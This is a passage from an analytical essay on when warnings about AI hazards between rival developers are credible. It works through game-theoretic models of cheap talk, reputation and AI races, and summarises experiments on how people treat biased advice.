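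The board can expect about 4.2 from this over the five periods, compared with 2.5 from the safe candidate. A receiver can likewise benefit from a hostile sender's warnings for years, as long as the sender has more to gain from being believed later than from lying now. A long record of accurate warnings about minor faults is therefore weak evidence that a request to stop just before a decisive breakthrough is honest. If both companies expect the race to end soon, neither has much reason to protect its reputation.

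The receiver could try to keep the sender honest by threatening never to listen again after a single lie. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) examines this "fool me once" rule for a sender who is the receiver's only source of information. Both sides would lose by never communicating again, so they can easily agree to start over. A sender who foresees this has less to fear from lying. The paper proves that agreements that survive this kind of renegotiation always give the receiver less than the best result that threats could otherwise secure.

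### Honest senders who keep quiet

Sobel assumed that a friendly sender tells the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, asked whether such a sender would. In his model, an adviser tells a decision maker which of two equally likely situations they are in, 0 or 1. Her information is usually right. She may be good, with the same aims as the decision maker, or biased, wanting the action that suits situation 1 whatever she has learned. The decision maker acts on her advice and then finds out what the situation was, and later they repeat the process.

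For hazard warnings, 1 means "the fault is severe" and 0 means "the fault is mild". Suppose the adviser's information is right three times in four, the decision maker starts with 50% trust, and a biased adviser always says "severe". The decision maker's trust then changes as follows:

- If she says "severe" and is wrong, it falls to 20%.
- If she says "severe" and is right, it still falls, to 43%.
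- If she says "mild", it rises to 100%, whether or not she is right.

A correct warning lowers trust because a biased adviser always warns when the fault is severe, while a good adviser misses a quarter of severe faults. In the example with Alder, a correct warning left trust unchanged only because an honest Alder never missed a severe fault. Morris proves that whenever the advice is at all informative, both kinds of adviser gain reputation by saying 0, whatever they have observed.

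The good adviser values her reputation only because it makes the decision maker listen next time. If the next decision matters enough, she will call a severe fault mild to protect it. That makes anyone who does warn look more biased, so the biased adviser also has less reason to warn. Morris shows that if the later decision is important enough compared with the present one, the first round of advice conveys no information. One of his examples is a Cold War analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but was not soft on communism and didn't want to appear so.

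Suspicion can also restrain a biased adviser and help the decision maker learn whom to trust. Morris finds that these benefits may be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice. Honest advice is certain to disappear completely only when the present decision is relatively unimportant, so the model mainly predicts that honest companies will keep quiet about moderate hazards to save their credibility for a catastrophe. Their silence would also deprive the receiver of smaller warnings that might have shown how good the sender's tests are.

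The result also depends on the kind of bias. In Sobel's model, the bad adviser wants the decision maker to be wrong in both situations, so she would hide severe faults as well as invent them, and an honest adviser can warn without looking like her. A competitor that shares the danger and gains from every pause is closer to Morris's biased adviser, so an honest competitor that warns may look biased. If honest competitors can prove afterwards what their tests showed, a concern for reputation can still keep them truthful.

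It is less clear whether a long relationship helps. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes another case in which the wish to look good destroys everything the two sides could gain, but it finds that they can avoid this loss if both have long-run aims. Rival governments usually have such aims. However, Morris gives an example in which even an extremely patient good adviser can't communicate anything.

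People who worry about AI seem to feel this pressure. Katja Grace, a researcher who writes about AI risk, recalls in *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* that several people have asked her whether the AI safety movement cried wolf over an earlier GPT model. She knows of nobody who did. She suspects that people who see real risks are afraid to speak because a false alarm could make the movement less credible when it warns of the next danger. That is one person's impression, but Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf*, also found that people were reluctant to warn about unlikely large-scale risks for fear of blame.

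Fear of looking incompetent can have a similar effect. *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026) models an analyst who may be an expert or a quack and chooses when to predict an event. Making a prediction lowers the analyst's reputation at first, and lowers it more if the prediction comes later, while staying silent slowly raises it. The analyst predicts anyway, hoping for a large reward if the event proves the prediction right. The model works only if a top reputation is worth much more than a good one. It also requires an event that shows whether the prediction was right, which hazard warnings often don't have.

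### When the receiver obeyed

In the example, Birch used its pause to find out that the fault was mild. If it had dropped the method instead, perhaps nobody would ever have known. A year without an accident after that would be no evidence about Alder, because the pause prevents an accident whether the fault is severe or not.

Birch would still trust Alder less. An honest Alder warns in 28% of cases and a manipulative one in every case, so the warning alone lowers Birch's trust from 0.70 to about 0.40. If Birch also mistakes the quiet year for proof that the fault was mild, its trust falls to 0.19. In both cases Birch ignores Alder's next warning, even though the first may have prevented a disaster.

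*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional forecasts as a remedy. Alder would say how likely an accident is if Birch continues and how likely it is if Birch pauses. If Birch paused and a year passed without an accident, that wouldn't contradict either forecast. But it also wouldn't confirm the forecast for continuing, which is the one Birch needs to check.

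The evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as a third company that may have kept using the method, or a test of Birch's half-trained model in isolation, if Birch can run one. Getting such evidence is feasible when the warning is about a fault in one training method. It is much harder if Alder warned that all models above some level of capability are dangerous and everyone stopped below that level, because no such model exists to test. Birch could learn more by ignoring the warning, but if the fault is severe, it would discover it through an accident.

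An adversary can also make a sound warning look like a false alarm. Kolb and Conitzer (2020), in *Crying about a strategic wolf*, study warnings about an attacker who can wait. By delaying, the attacker makes the expert who gave the warning look like an alarmist and adds to the decision maker's fatigue. The delays also make the expert less tempted to exaggerate, because they already produce many false alarms. A company could have this problem when it warns Birch about hackers stealing its models, but not when it warns about a fault in a training method, because no adversary chooses when the fault causes harm.

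### When a 10% risk does not come about

Suppose Alder says there is a 10% chance of an accident this year, Birch takes some precautions that don't affect that chance, and no accident occurs. Under Alder's forecast, this outcome had a 90% chance. In Kat Woods's *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers take the boy's warning of a 5% chance to mean that there is a wolf. They stop coming after two false alarms and are eaten on the third day.

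Birch can work out how much trust Alder should lose. Say Birch again starts with 70% trust that Alder's figure is right, and thinks the true risk is 1% if it is wrong. A year without an accident has a 90% probability if Alder is right and 99% if Alder is wrong, so Birch's trust falls only to 68%. After ten such forecasts about separate dangers, and no accidents, its trust would be 47%. An accident after the first forecast would have raised it to 96%.

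Exaggeration makes this worse for Alder. If it believes the risk is 10% but announces 50%, a year without an accident lowers Birch's trust from 70% to 54%. A sender that expects to issue many more warnings therefore has a selfish reason to give its honest estimate as a number. If Alder says only that something terrible may happen, Birch can't calculate how much a year without an accident should lower its trust, and may remember the warning as a firm prediction.

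Grace wants people to collect and score long records of forecasts instead of denouncing every danger that fails to appear. She points out that if a wolf attack is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, it is worth putting up with up to 99 false alarms to stop one attack. A reader replied that the shepherd's neighbours may see it differently. If an attack would be only ten times as bad for them as a false alarm, they would be right to stop coming long before the shepherd should stop calling. Two AI companies could disagree in the same way without either lying, for example because a pause would hurt one much more than the other.

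Scoring also requires many forecasts with known outcomes. It could work for warnings about security holes or faults in particular models, but a danger that could occur only once leaves almost nothing to score until it is too late. For such a danger, a receiver can at best check the sender's record on smaller questions, and as Sobel's model shows, a patient manipulator would make sure this record was good.

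### When many speakers count as one

If Birch is in another country, it may keep a single track record for companies, academics, legislators and campaigners. Suppose it would put 95% trust in a university researcher if it judged her separately. Her warning would then raise its estimated probability of a severe fault from 0.20 to 0.63. If Birch instead gives her the 19% trust it has in Alder after the false alarm, the same warning raises the estimate only to 0.23.

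Pooling can discredit a country's warnings even if everybody in it is honest. If ten honest developers test the same method independently, each with Alder's 10% rate of mistaken warnings, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them warns when the fault is mild. If Birch notices only that "the Americans" have issued a warning, its estimate rises to just 0.28 and it carries on. If it had counted the warnings, two independent ones would have raised its estimate to 0.96. And if only one of the ten had warned, Birch would have known that the fault was mild, because an honest developer never misses a severe fault in this example.

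Birch is sometimes right to pool the speakers, though. If two developers relied on the same flawed test, the second warning adds nothing to the first. A government may also repeat the warnings that suit its policy and ignore the others, so Birch hears a biased selection of honest statements. How far Birch should pool the speakers therefore depends on how much their evidence and interests overlap.

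Pooling also changes how developers behave. If Alder's false alarm damages the credibility of ten developers equally, Alder bears only a tenth of the damage and has less reason to check its tests before it warns. Careful developers lose credibility because of others' mistakes, and may press each other to keep quiet. A developer can show that its judgment is independent by publicly disputing a compatriot's weak warning, especially if it would have gained from the pause the warning called for.

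## Theory: models of AI developers that warn a competitor

Most of the theory of suspect warnings comes from models of advisers, job applicants and hostile navies. A few theorists have now modelled AI developers. In these models the developers are racing each other, so a rival may also learn from a warning who is ahead, and it may feel unable to slow down even if it believes the warning.

### Two laboratories with private alarms

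*A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) starts from the familiar problem that a race makes warnings look manipulative. It models two competing AI laboratories, each with a private early warning system. Each laboratory decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

The model's first result is a "hysteresis trap" (hysteresis is a lag between a cause and its effect). The laboratories fear losing their position in the race, so they don't act until the risk is too high, and even compelling warnings fail to trigger coordinated safety work.

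This could happen with the following invented numbers. Suppose an accident with its own model would cost Birch 1,000, and a safety project costing 50 would halve the chance of one. The project is worth doing if that chance exceeds 10%. But if Alder carries on during the project, Birch also loses 150 worth of market position, and the project is worth doing only if the chance exceeds 40%. Alder is in the same situation. If both alarms show a 25% risk and both companies believe them, neither starts its project, although each would be 75 better off if both did.

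The second result is that a laboratory can undermine trust in shared evidence by disclosing it selectively to make a warning look more severe, even if it fabricates nothing. With the earlier test, which flags 90% of severe faults and 10% of mild ones, a single bad result raises Birch's estimate of the probability that the fault is severe from 20% to 69%. If Alder runs twenty independent tests and shows Birch only the worst result, it will have a bad one to show 88% of the time even when the fault is mild, so Birch's estimate should rise only to 22%. If Birch can't tell how many tests Alder ran, it also has reason to discount a bad result from an honest Alder that ran only one.

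According to the paper, a warning is most credible to a rival that is close to verifying the evidence itself. This is plausible, because Alder gains little from hiding results that Birch will soon obtain on its own. Unfortunately, such a rival probably needs the warning least. A rival two years behind has no model on which to repeat the tests, so it has to rely on the results Alder chooses to share.

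### When proof makes the rival hurry

Ding (2026) found in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that a warning can backfire even when the rival fully believes it, so proving the danger may not be enough to slow the rival down. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so proof of a danger is also some evidence that the sender has made progress. A rival that fears falling behind may respond by speeding up.

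Ding, a finance researcher at Renmin University of China, begins with a case from April 2026. Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it restricted access while helping defenders patch them. The announcement revealed both the danger and that Anthropic had a model able to find it. Ding acknowledges that this isn't a clean test of the theory. Anthropic also published benchmark results, and the public record doesn't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. OpenAI's chief executive called the announcement "fear-based marketing". There is better evidence that news of progress can prompt a rival to act. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

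In the model, Alder tests its own system and may find proof of a hazard. It may also be ahead, meaning that it has passed a technical milestone but Birch could still catch up. Alder can publish a warning only if it has proof, and even then it can choose to stay silent. A warning lets outside defenders reduce the danger. Birch sees whether Alder has published a warning, then either keeps to its planned pace or accelerates.

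| Symbol | Meaning | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that Alder finds proof of a hazard | 0.2 |
| q | Chance that Alder is ahead if it has proof | 0.6 |
| q₀ | Chance that Alder is ahead if it has none | 0.1 |
| v_H, v_L | Birch's gain from accelerating if Alder is ahead (H) or not (L) | 10, 0 |
| c | Birch's cost of accelerating, whether or not there is a hazard | 2 |
| h | Birch's extra cost of accelerating if the hazard is real | 2 |
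| u | How likely a lead must be for Birch to accelerate after a warning | 0.4 |
| K_H, K_L | Alder's loss if Birch accelerates and Alder is ahead (H) or not (L) | 2, 1 |
| b | Alder's gain from warning | 1.4 or 2.1 |
| k | Alder's cost of preparing a warning, which only Alder knows | Anywhere from 0 to C, all equally likely |
| C | The highest possible value of k | 5 |
| x | Chance that Birch accelerates after a warning | To be found |

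After a warning, Birch knows the hazard is real. If it accelerates, it loses c + h and gains v_H if Alder is ahead or v_L if not. Accelerating is therefore worthwhile if the chance that Alder is ahead is at least u = (c + h − v_L)/(v_H − v_L) = 4/10 = 0.4.

Before it hears anything, Birch puts that chance at 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2 and keeps to its planned pace. If an inspector published every proof Alder found, each one would raise Birch's estimate to q = 0.6 and lead Birch to accelerate.

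But Alder chooses what to publish. It warns only if its gain b exceeds the cost k plus its expected loss from Birch's response. That loss is K_H x if Alder is ahead and a smaller K_L x if it isn't, so Alder warns less often when it is ahead. A voluntary warning is therefore weaker evidence of a lead than a compulsory one.

Suppose b is 1.4. If Birch never accelerated after warnings, Alder would warn equally often whether or not it was ahead. Each warning would then raise Birch's estimate to 0.6, and Birch would want to accelerate. If Birch always accelerated, Alder would never warn when it was ahead, because it would lose 2 to gain 1.4. A warning would then prove that Alder wasn't ahead, and Birch would have no reason to accelerate. In equilibrium, Birch accelerates after some warnings, just often enough that a warning leaves its estimate at 0.4, where it is indifferent between accelerating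 and not.

Ding's Theorem 1 gives the exact frequency. In the only equilibrium in which Alder ever warns, Birch never accelerates after silence. After a warning, it accelerates with probability x:

- If q ≤ u, then x = 0.
- If q > u, then x = b/b†, or 1 if b is larger than b†, where b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u).

The threshold b† is the gain from warning at which Birch begins to accelerate after every warning. Here it is 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1)/0.2 = 2.8. When Alder has proof, it warns with probability (b − K_H x)/C if it is ahead and (b − K_L x)/C if it isn't.

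| | b = 1.4 | b = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Birch accelerates after a warning | 50% | 75% |
| Chance that Alder warns if it has proof and is ahead | 8% | 12% |
| Chance that Alder warns if it has proof and is not ahead | 18% | 27% |
| Birch's estimate, after a warning, that Alder is ahead | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule. At b = 1.4, for instance, it is (0.6 × 0.08)/(0.6 × 0.08 + 0.4 × 0.18) = 0.048/0.12 = 0.4.

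If b is no greater than K_L, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody warns. Birch would take any warning as a sign that Alder is ahead and accelerate, so Alder keeps even proven dangers to itself. Ding thinks this equilibrium is fragile, because a laboratory that isn't ahead has more to gain from warning than one that is. If Birch reasoned that way, it would interpret an unexpected warning as a sign that Alder wasn't ahead, and wouldn't accelerate.

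### Rewards for warning

Governments might want to pay laboratories to report hazards. In the example, a reward that raises b from 1.4 to 2.1 increases the number of warnings by half. But Birch also accelerates after a larger share of them, so the number of warnings followed by acceleration rises by 125%. An official who checked the published warnings could easily miss that the race had sped up, because the warnings would still be true and their senders would be no more likely to be ahead than before.

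Birch's estimate stays at exactly 0.4 only because the model has one kind of rival, with one threshold. Ding also considers rivals with different costs of accelerating. A larger reward then raises their estimates somewhat, but by less than it would if they didn't respond to warnings.

Each warning cuts the probability of an accident by σ because defenders act on it, but the probability rises by d₁ if Birch accelerates despite a real hazard. On average, a warning therefore reduces the risk only if σ is greater than d₁x.

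Suppose first that Alder gets no outside reward, so that it gains from a warning only because an accident becomes less likely. Ding proves that voluntary warnings then always reduce the expected risk of an accident. Alder pays to prepare the warning and may lose business when Birch accelerates, so it warns only if doing so makes an accident less likely, after allowing for Birch's response.

An outside reward removes this guarantee. With a reward s, b = L_Aσ + s, where L_A is Alder's loss from an accident. Suppose L_A is 20, σ is 0.025 and d₁ is 0.04. Avoiding accidents is then worth 0.5 to Alder, and the rest of b is the reward. Warnings reduce the risk only while x is below 0.025/0.04 = 0.625, or equivalently while b is below 1.75. They lower the probability of an accident by 0.012 percentage points at b = 1.4 and raise it by 0.018 percentage points at b = 2.1.

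Some reward may still be worthwhile, because Alder ignores Birch's losses when it decides whether to warn. With these numbers, the risk is lowest at a reward of 0.375. If Alder itself had enough to lose from an accident, the best reward would be zero.

Ding counts publicity among the outside rewards, so the guarantee doesn't cover a company that wins customers or investors by announcing how dangerous its unreleased model is, even if the announcement is true. It also doesn't seem to cover a company that hopes to gain business when a rival slows down, since that hope could also make it willing to send a warning that does nothing for safety.

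### Telling the defenders but not the rival

Alder could instead report a hazard confidentially to those who can fix it. If that were the only channel and nothing leaked, Birch would learn nothing and would keep to its planned pace.

More realistically, both channels exist and the confidential one reaches fewer defenders. Suppose a confidential report cuts the risk of an accident by 0.02 instead of 0.025, and Alder receives the same reward for either kind of report. In the example with b = 1.4, Alder would gain 1.3 from reporting confidentially.

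| With b = 1.4 | Public warnings only | Confidential channel added |
|---|---|---|
| Birch accelerates after a public warning | 50% | 5% |
| Alder warns publicly when ahead | 8% | 12% |
| Alder reports confidentially when ahead | – | 14% |
| Alder warns publicly when not ahead | 18% | 27% |
| Birch's estimate, after a public warning, that Alder is ahead | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Change in the probability of an accident, in percentage points | −0.012 | −0.116 |

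Alder now gives up only 0.1 by avoiding publicity. When ahead, Alder would send every report confidentially if it expected to lose more than 0.1 from Birch's response to a public warning. A public warning would then prove that Alder wasn't ahead, and Birch would stop responding. So Birch can accelerate only 5% of the time, because 5% of K_H is 0.1. In Ding's illustration, which uses different numbers, the extra channel reduces acceleration from 61% to 8% and makes the fall in accident risk more than six times as large.

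However, the model is of little use for studying a sender that wants its rival to stop, because Birch can't go slower than its planned pace and a confidential report to defenders can't persuade a rival that never sees it. Confidentiality suits software flaws that somebody else can patch, but it helps much less if the only remedy is for Birch to abandon its training method.

### Close rivals and distant ones

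News that a competitor is ahead doesn't always speed a company up. Ding's model assumes that Birch could still catch up, and he notes that an insurmountable lead would discourage Birch instead. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies how much the distance between rivals matters.

Emery-Xu and colleagues model two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous military technology. Each starts with some level of capability and decides how much performance to sacrifice for safety. The winner uses the technology, and if it has neglected safety, a disaster may harm both states equally. They compare races in which neither state knows either side's capability, in which each knows only its own, and in which both capabilities are public.

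Making capabilities public can reduce the danger or increase it. States that discover a wide gap between them compete less, while states that discover they are close cut corners on safety to win. Which effect is stronger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of winning. Public information is safer than private information if luck plays a large part, but it can be more dangerous if the race is very decisive and the states are bitter enemies.

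In the most decisive race with public capabilities, a leader that wins uses the technology safely with probability Δ/η, up to a maximum of 1. Here Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, and η is the enmity between the states, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much a state minds losing to the other. At an enmity of 0.9, a lead of 0.9 removes the danger, a lead of 0.45 leaves a 50% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.09 leaves a 90% chance.

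One public warning may therefore have opposite effects on two rivals. A company a few months behind Alder may take it as a reason to hurry, while a company years behind may give up the race and concentrate on safety or other products. If Alder wants to slow its closest competitor, it has reason to prove the hazard while revealing as little as possible about its lead. But that competitor will want to know which model produced the evidence.

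A developer that exaggerates what its AI system can do, hoping to frighten a rival into caution, could instead provoke the rival to speed up, a risk that simpler models leave out. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American intelligence also overestimated the Soviet programme, and the United States built up its own forces rapidly. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The example illustrates the model but does not test it, and Khrushchev was trying to intimidate, not to warn of a shared hazard.

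### How much danger it takes to hold a race back

A rival that believes the warning may still carry on because it expects the sender to cheat on any joint slowdown. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two companies that care only about profit would hold back without a government forcing them to.

In the model, each company can develop at any speed up to a maximum. A safety threshold, which represents factors such as the state of safety research, also advances, but more slowly than the companies can. Whenever the more advanced company is above the threshold, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits. Each company earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does. The companies can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as the threshold.

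If each company immediately sees what the other does, the outcome depends on the level of risk. When the risk is low, pacing can't last, because either company would do better by racing. When it is intermediate, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so the companies may both hold back, or they may both race because each expects the other to. When the risk is high enough, pacing is an equilibrium but unconditional racing is not, because a company would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

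Fudenberg and Koh then assume that a company's progress stays hidden until it deploys the model. A company that cheats can build a lead before the other company finds out, and keep it after the other starts racing too. The longer progress stays hidden, the bigger the lead, so it takes a greater risk of disaster to deter cheating.

Putting numbers into their formulas shows how quickly the requirement rises. Suppose a year at full speed raises a company's own profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%, both companies discount future profits by 30% a year, and safety advances at half of full speed. For simplicity, also assume that the yearly risk of disaster is the same however far the leader is above the threshold.

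| Yearly risk of disaster above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| 5% or less | None |
| 6% | 10 months |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 8% | 3½ years |
| 9% | 6 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

Even where pacing can hold, it isn't guaranteed, because with any lag racing is also an equilibrium. If both companies plan to race, neither would gain by changing its plan at the outset while the other kept to its own.

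Both companies know the true risk in this model, so Fudenberg and Koh don't discuss warnings. But their result suggests a further reason to exaggerate, though this is an inference from the model, not one of their findings. Suppose the true risk is 6% and only Alder knows it. Alder has let in outside evaluators, so Birch would notice at once if Alder cheated. Birch is secretive and could cheat for two years before Alder noticed. Alder would keep to a joint slowdown at 6%, but Birch would do so only if it believed the risk was just over 7% or higher, so Alder is tempted to tell Birch that the risk is 8%.

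In this case, Alder wants a slowdown that would benefit both companies, not a chance to overtake Birch. It exaggerates the risk because the true figure wouldn't deter Birch from cheating. A dishonest Alder without evaluators might also claim 8%, then race in secret while Birch held back. Birch can foresee both possibilities and should discount the claim, as it would any cheap talk. Faster detection would remove the first motive, because the true figure of 6% would be enough to deter Birch if Alder could spot cheating within ten months.

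Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag by opening a company's internal work to ongoing review by an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Such review is usually proposed as a way to catch cheating, but it would also mean that a sender has to claim less danger.

### A catastrophe that cancels out

In a bleaker model, the rival's estimate of the danger hardly matters. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, describes a race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). In the model, the first developer to deploy it wins nearly everything, and a catastrophe would hurt the winner and the loser equally.

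Suppose the first deployment has a 20% chance of causing ruin, in which case each side loses D. Otherwise, the winner gains 100 and the loser gets nothing. Birch is certain that Alder will deploy if Birch doesn't. Waiting is worth −0.2D to Birch, and deploying first is worth 80 − 0.2D, so deploying is better by 80 whether D is a thousand or a billion. Tan finds that a greater catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which developers deploy at an expected loss. He also argues that a smaller disaster, which many people hope would act as a warning shot, wouldn't stop the race.

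The argument depends on Tan's assumption that Birch's restraint has no effect on Alder. If Alder would wait whenever Birch did, waiting would be worth 0, and the size of the catastrophe would determine Birch's choice, since Birch would deploy only if D were less than 400. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, companies observe each other and respond, which is largely why a greater danger can make them more cautious. If Tan's assumption fits the AI race better, Alder gains nothing by making its warning more alarming, and would do better to offer Birch a way to verify that Alder has stopped.

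Even then, Birch has to believe that Alder is willing to stop. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a company can't be sure whether its rival is rational or the kind that never stops. When the companies have little trust that their rival is rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster, although both know the danger and would prefer to stop together. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop immediately or race until disaster strikes.

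Faster detection doesn't always help here, because it also means a company loses less by waiting until the other has stopped. A moderate improvement in detection can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop at once, and a larger improvement can restore it.

### Proof, shared loss and who leads

These models answer different questions because they start from different assumptions.

| Model | What the rival knows about the danger | Who suffers from a disaster | What the rival knows about who leads |
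|---|---|---|---|
| *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* | It sees evidence that the sender may have selected | Catastrophic risk from future AI in general | Both laboratories fear for their position |
| Ding | The sender has proved it | Both, perhaps unequally | It infers the sender's progress from the warning |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Everything | Both, equally | Nothing, its own capability, or both capabilities |
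| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Everything | Both lose all future profits | It sees the other's progress after a lag |

The early-warning model is the only one in which the rival is unsure whether the sender has exaggerated the danger. In the others, the rival knows the danger, but in several of them it may still not slow down. It may speed up because it has learned that it is behind, or carry on because it can't observe the other side or doesn't trust it to stop. A rival's decision to keep racing after a warning is therefore poor evidence that it disbelieved the warning.

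Sharing the loss isn't enough to produce restraint either. Ding's guarantee that unrewarded warnings reduce the risk holds only if Alder has something to lose from an accident. But shared loss doesn't have this effect in Tan's model, where Birch can't avoid the catastrophe by waiting.

Developers may also have mixed reasons for wanting rules. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy describes a 2026 model by the political economist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors that helps explain why some AI leaders warn of disaster and ask for regulation while investing billions in the race. Common rules can relieve each company of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. So a company that warns of the danger while racing may be honest about it, though it also gains if its rivals must obey the same rules.

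The clearest disagreement comes from the assumptions about who leads. On the suspicious reading of hazard warnings, a leader warns to protect its lead. In Ding's model, a leader has more reason to keep quiet, because a warning encourages its rivals to try to catch up. A leader that warns loudly anyway must gain a lot from doing so. It may be very afraid of an accident, value the publicity, or hope to hold a rival back, and the warning alone doesn't show which.

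Ding proposes comparing laboratories' voluntary public warnings with mandatory confidential logs of all their safety evaluations. If he is right, an overseer would find that the most advanced laboratories had withheld more of their proven hazards. If leaders instead use warnings to slow their rivals, the overseer should find that they published alarming results and left out tests that found no hazard.

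## Experiments and field studies: what people do with interested advice and false alarms

Theorists usually assume that a receiver like Birch corrects exactly for what it knows about the sender's motives. Experimenters have tested this by giving people advice from someone who gains by misleading them and measuring how much they believe it. Other researchers have studied how people respond after false alarms, mostly weather warnings.

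### Senders who want a higher number

Cai and Wang tested Sobel and Crawford's theory on students, mostly UCLA undergraduates, in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003), a draft of a paper published in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2006. In each round, a computer drew 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and showed the number only to the sender. The sender sent a message about it, and the receiver then chose a number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the true number, while the sender earned most if the receiver's choice exceeded it by d, a bias both players knew. No two students played each other twice.

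At a bias of 0.5, the theory allows complete honesty. At a bias of 4, it predicts that messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them, always choosing 5. The table compares the theory's most informative equilibrium with what the students did in the three main sessions, which had 28, 32 and 32 players. A correlation of 1 means two numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no such connection.

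| Bias d | Truth and message (theory / observed) | Message and choice (theory / observed) | Truth and choice (theory / observed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 / 0.39 | 0.00 / 0.54 | 0.00 / 0.21 |

As the theory predicts, messages became less informative as the bias grew. But at every bias above 0.5, senders told more of the truth and receivers relied on their messages more than the theory allows.

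At a bias of 4, this trust left receivers with an average of 65.8 points a round, when they could have expected 71.6 by ignoring every message and choosing 5. Senders earned 36.9, more than the predicted 29.5.

The messages carried some information, but receivers took them too literally. When a sender with a bias of 4 said "5", the true number was 1 in 44% of cases, 3 in 16%, 5 in 29%, and 7 or 9 in 11%. Under the game's payoff formula, a receiver who took the message at face value would earn about 70 points on average, and one who chose 3 would earn about 80.

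This correction is hard to make in practice because senders differ. Cai and Wang could sort about three quarters of their students by how many steps ahead they thought. The simplest senders tell the truth, and the simplest receivers believe them. Senders one step up name the number they want the receiver to choose, and receivers at that level subtract the bias from what they hear. If an honest Alder reports a danger of 5 and Birch subtracts 4, Birch prepares for a danger of 1.

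Later experiments produced similar results. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found that students in Taiwan told the truth more often than the theory predicts, though their behaviour was closer to the theory in a simpler game with only three possible numbers. Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz had sellers describe an asset's quality to buyers in a market where their interests conflicted so much that the theory predicts no trade. There was more trade than when sellers couldn't talk, but mainly because gullible buyers paid too much.

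These results may arise because senders had to state a number, which invites them to inflate it. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, tested this on 74 people in Pittsburgh, most of them undergraduates. The hidden number lay between −100 and 100, and the sender wanted the receiver's answer to be either 40 or 80 above it. Some senders chose a number on a slider and others wrote whatever they liked. Free text moved behaviour further from the theory. The correlation between the hidden number and the receiver's answer was 0.64 with text and 0.47 with numbers.

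Receivers gained little from the richer messages when the conflict was large. With a bias of 80, their answers were off by about 50 on average with numbers and 47 with text. They would also have been off by about 50 if they had ignored every message and always answered 0. Senders with this bias earned about $1.16 more a round with text than with numbers. With a bias of 40, listening helped, as receivers were off by about 37 with numbers and 30 with text, compared with 41 in the theory's best equilibrium. A long, well-written warning from a strongly biased rival may therefore benefit the rival more than the reader.

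*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites some earlier experiments in which people gave biased messages too much weight and others in which they discounted them too strongly. Researchers are now asking whether language models have the same tendencies. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), for instance, sets up a test of whether models that advise somebody with different interests are also more truthful than the theory predicts.

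Senders can also earn trust in order to abuse it later, as Sobel's model of credibility predicts. *How to Lie If You Must* (2025) tests a model of deception on data from an online experiment and describes senders using true signals to build trust that they may later exploit.

### What listeners make of a motive

In an experiment by Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human*, a psychology textbook, explains that people trust speakers more when the speakers have nothing to gain.

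Bayes' rule supports this reaction. Suppose Birch starts with a 20% estimate of a danger and hears a warning from a company that would lose heavily from the pause it recommends. If such a company would warn in half of the cases where the danger is real and 2% of the cases where it isn't, Birch's estimate should rise to 86%. A warning from the competitor that gained from a pause raised it to only about 28%.

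The criminal's interest was obvious to everybody, but an AI developer's often isn't. A leading company that asks for rules on its whole industry may seem to American listeners to be giving up revenue. A Chinese listener who thinks the rules would protect an American lead sees no sacrifice, and so has no added reason to believe the company. A sender could also argue against a small interest of its own to serve a larger one.

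Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that a sender who admits to a motive can make matters worse. People generally discounted biased advice too little, even when they knew about the adviser's conflict of interest. Disclosure could also make the advice more biased. Advisers felt morally entitled to exaggerate once they had given fair warning, and they had a strategic reason to exaggerate because they expected listeners to discount what they said. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined these two mechanisms in further experiments.

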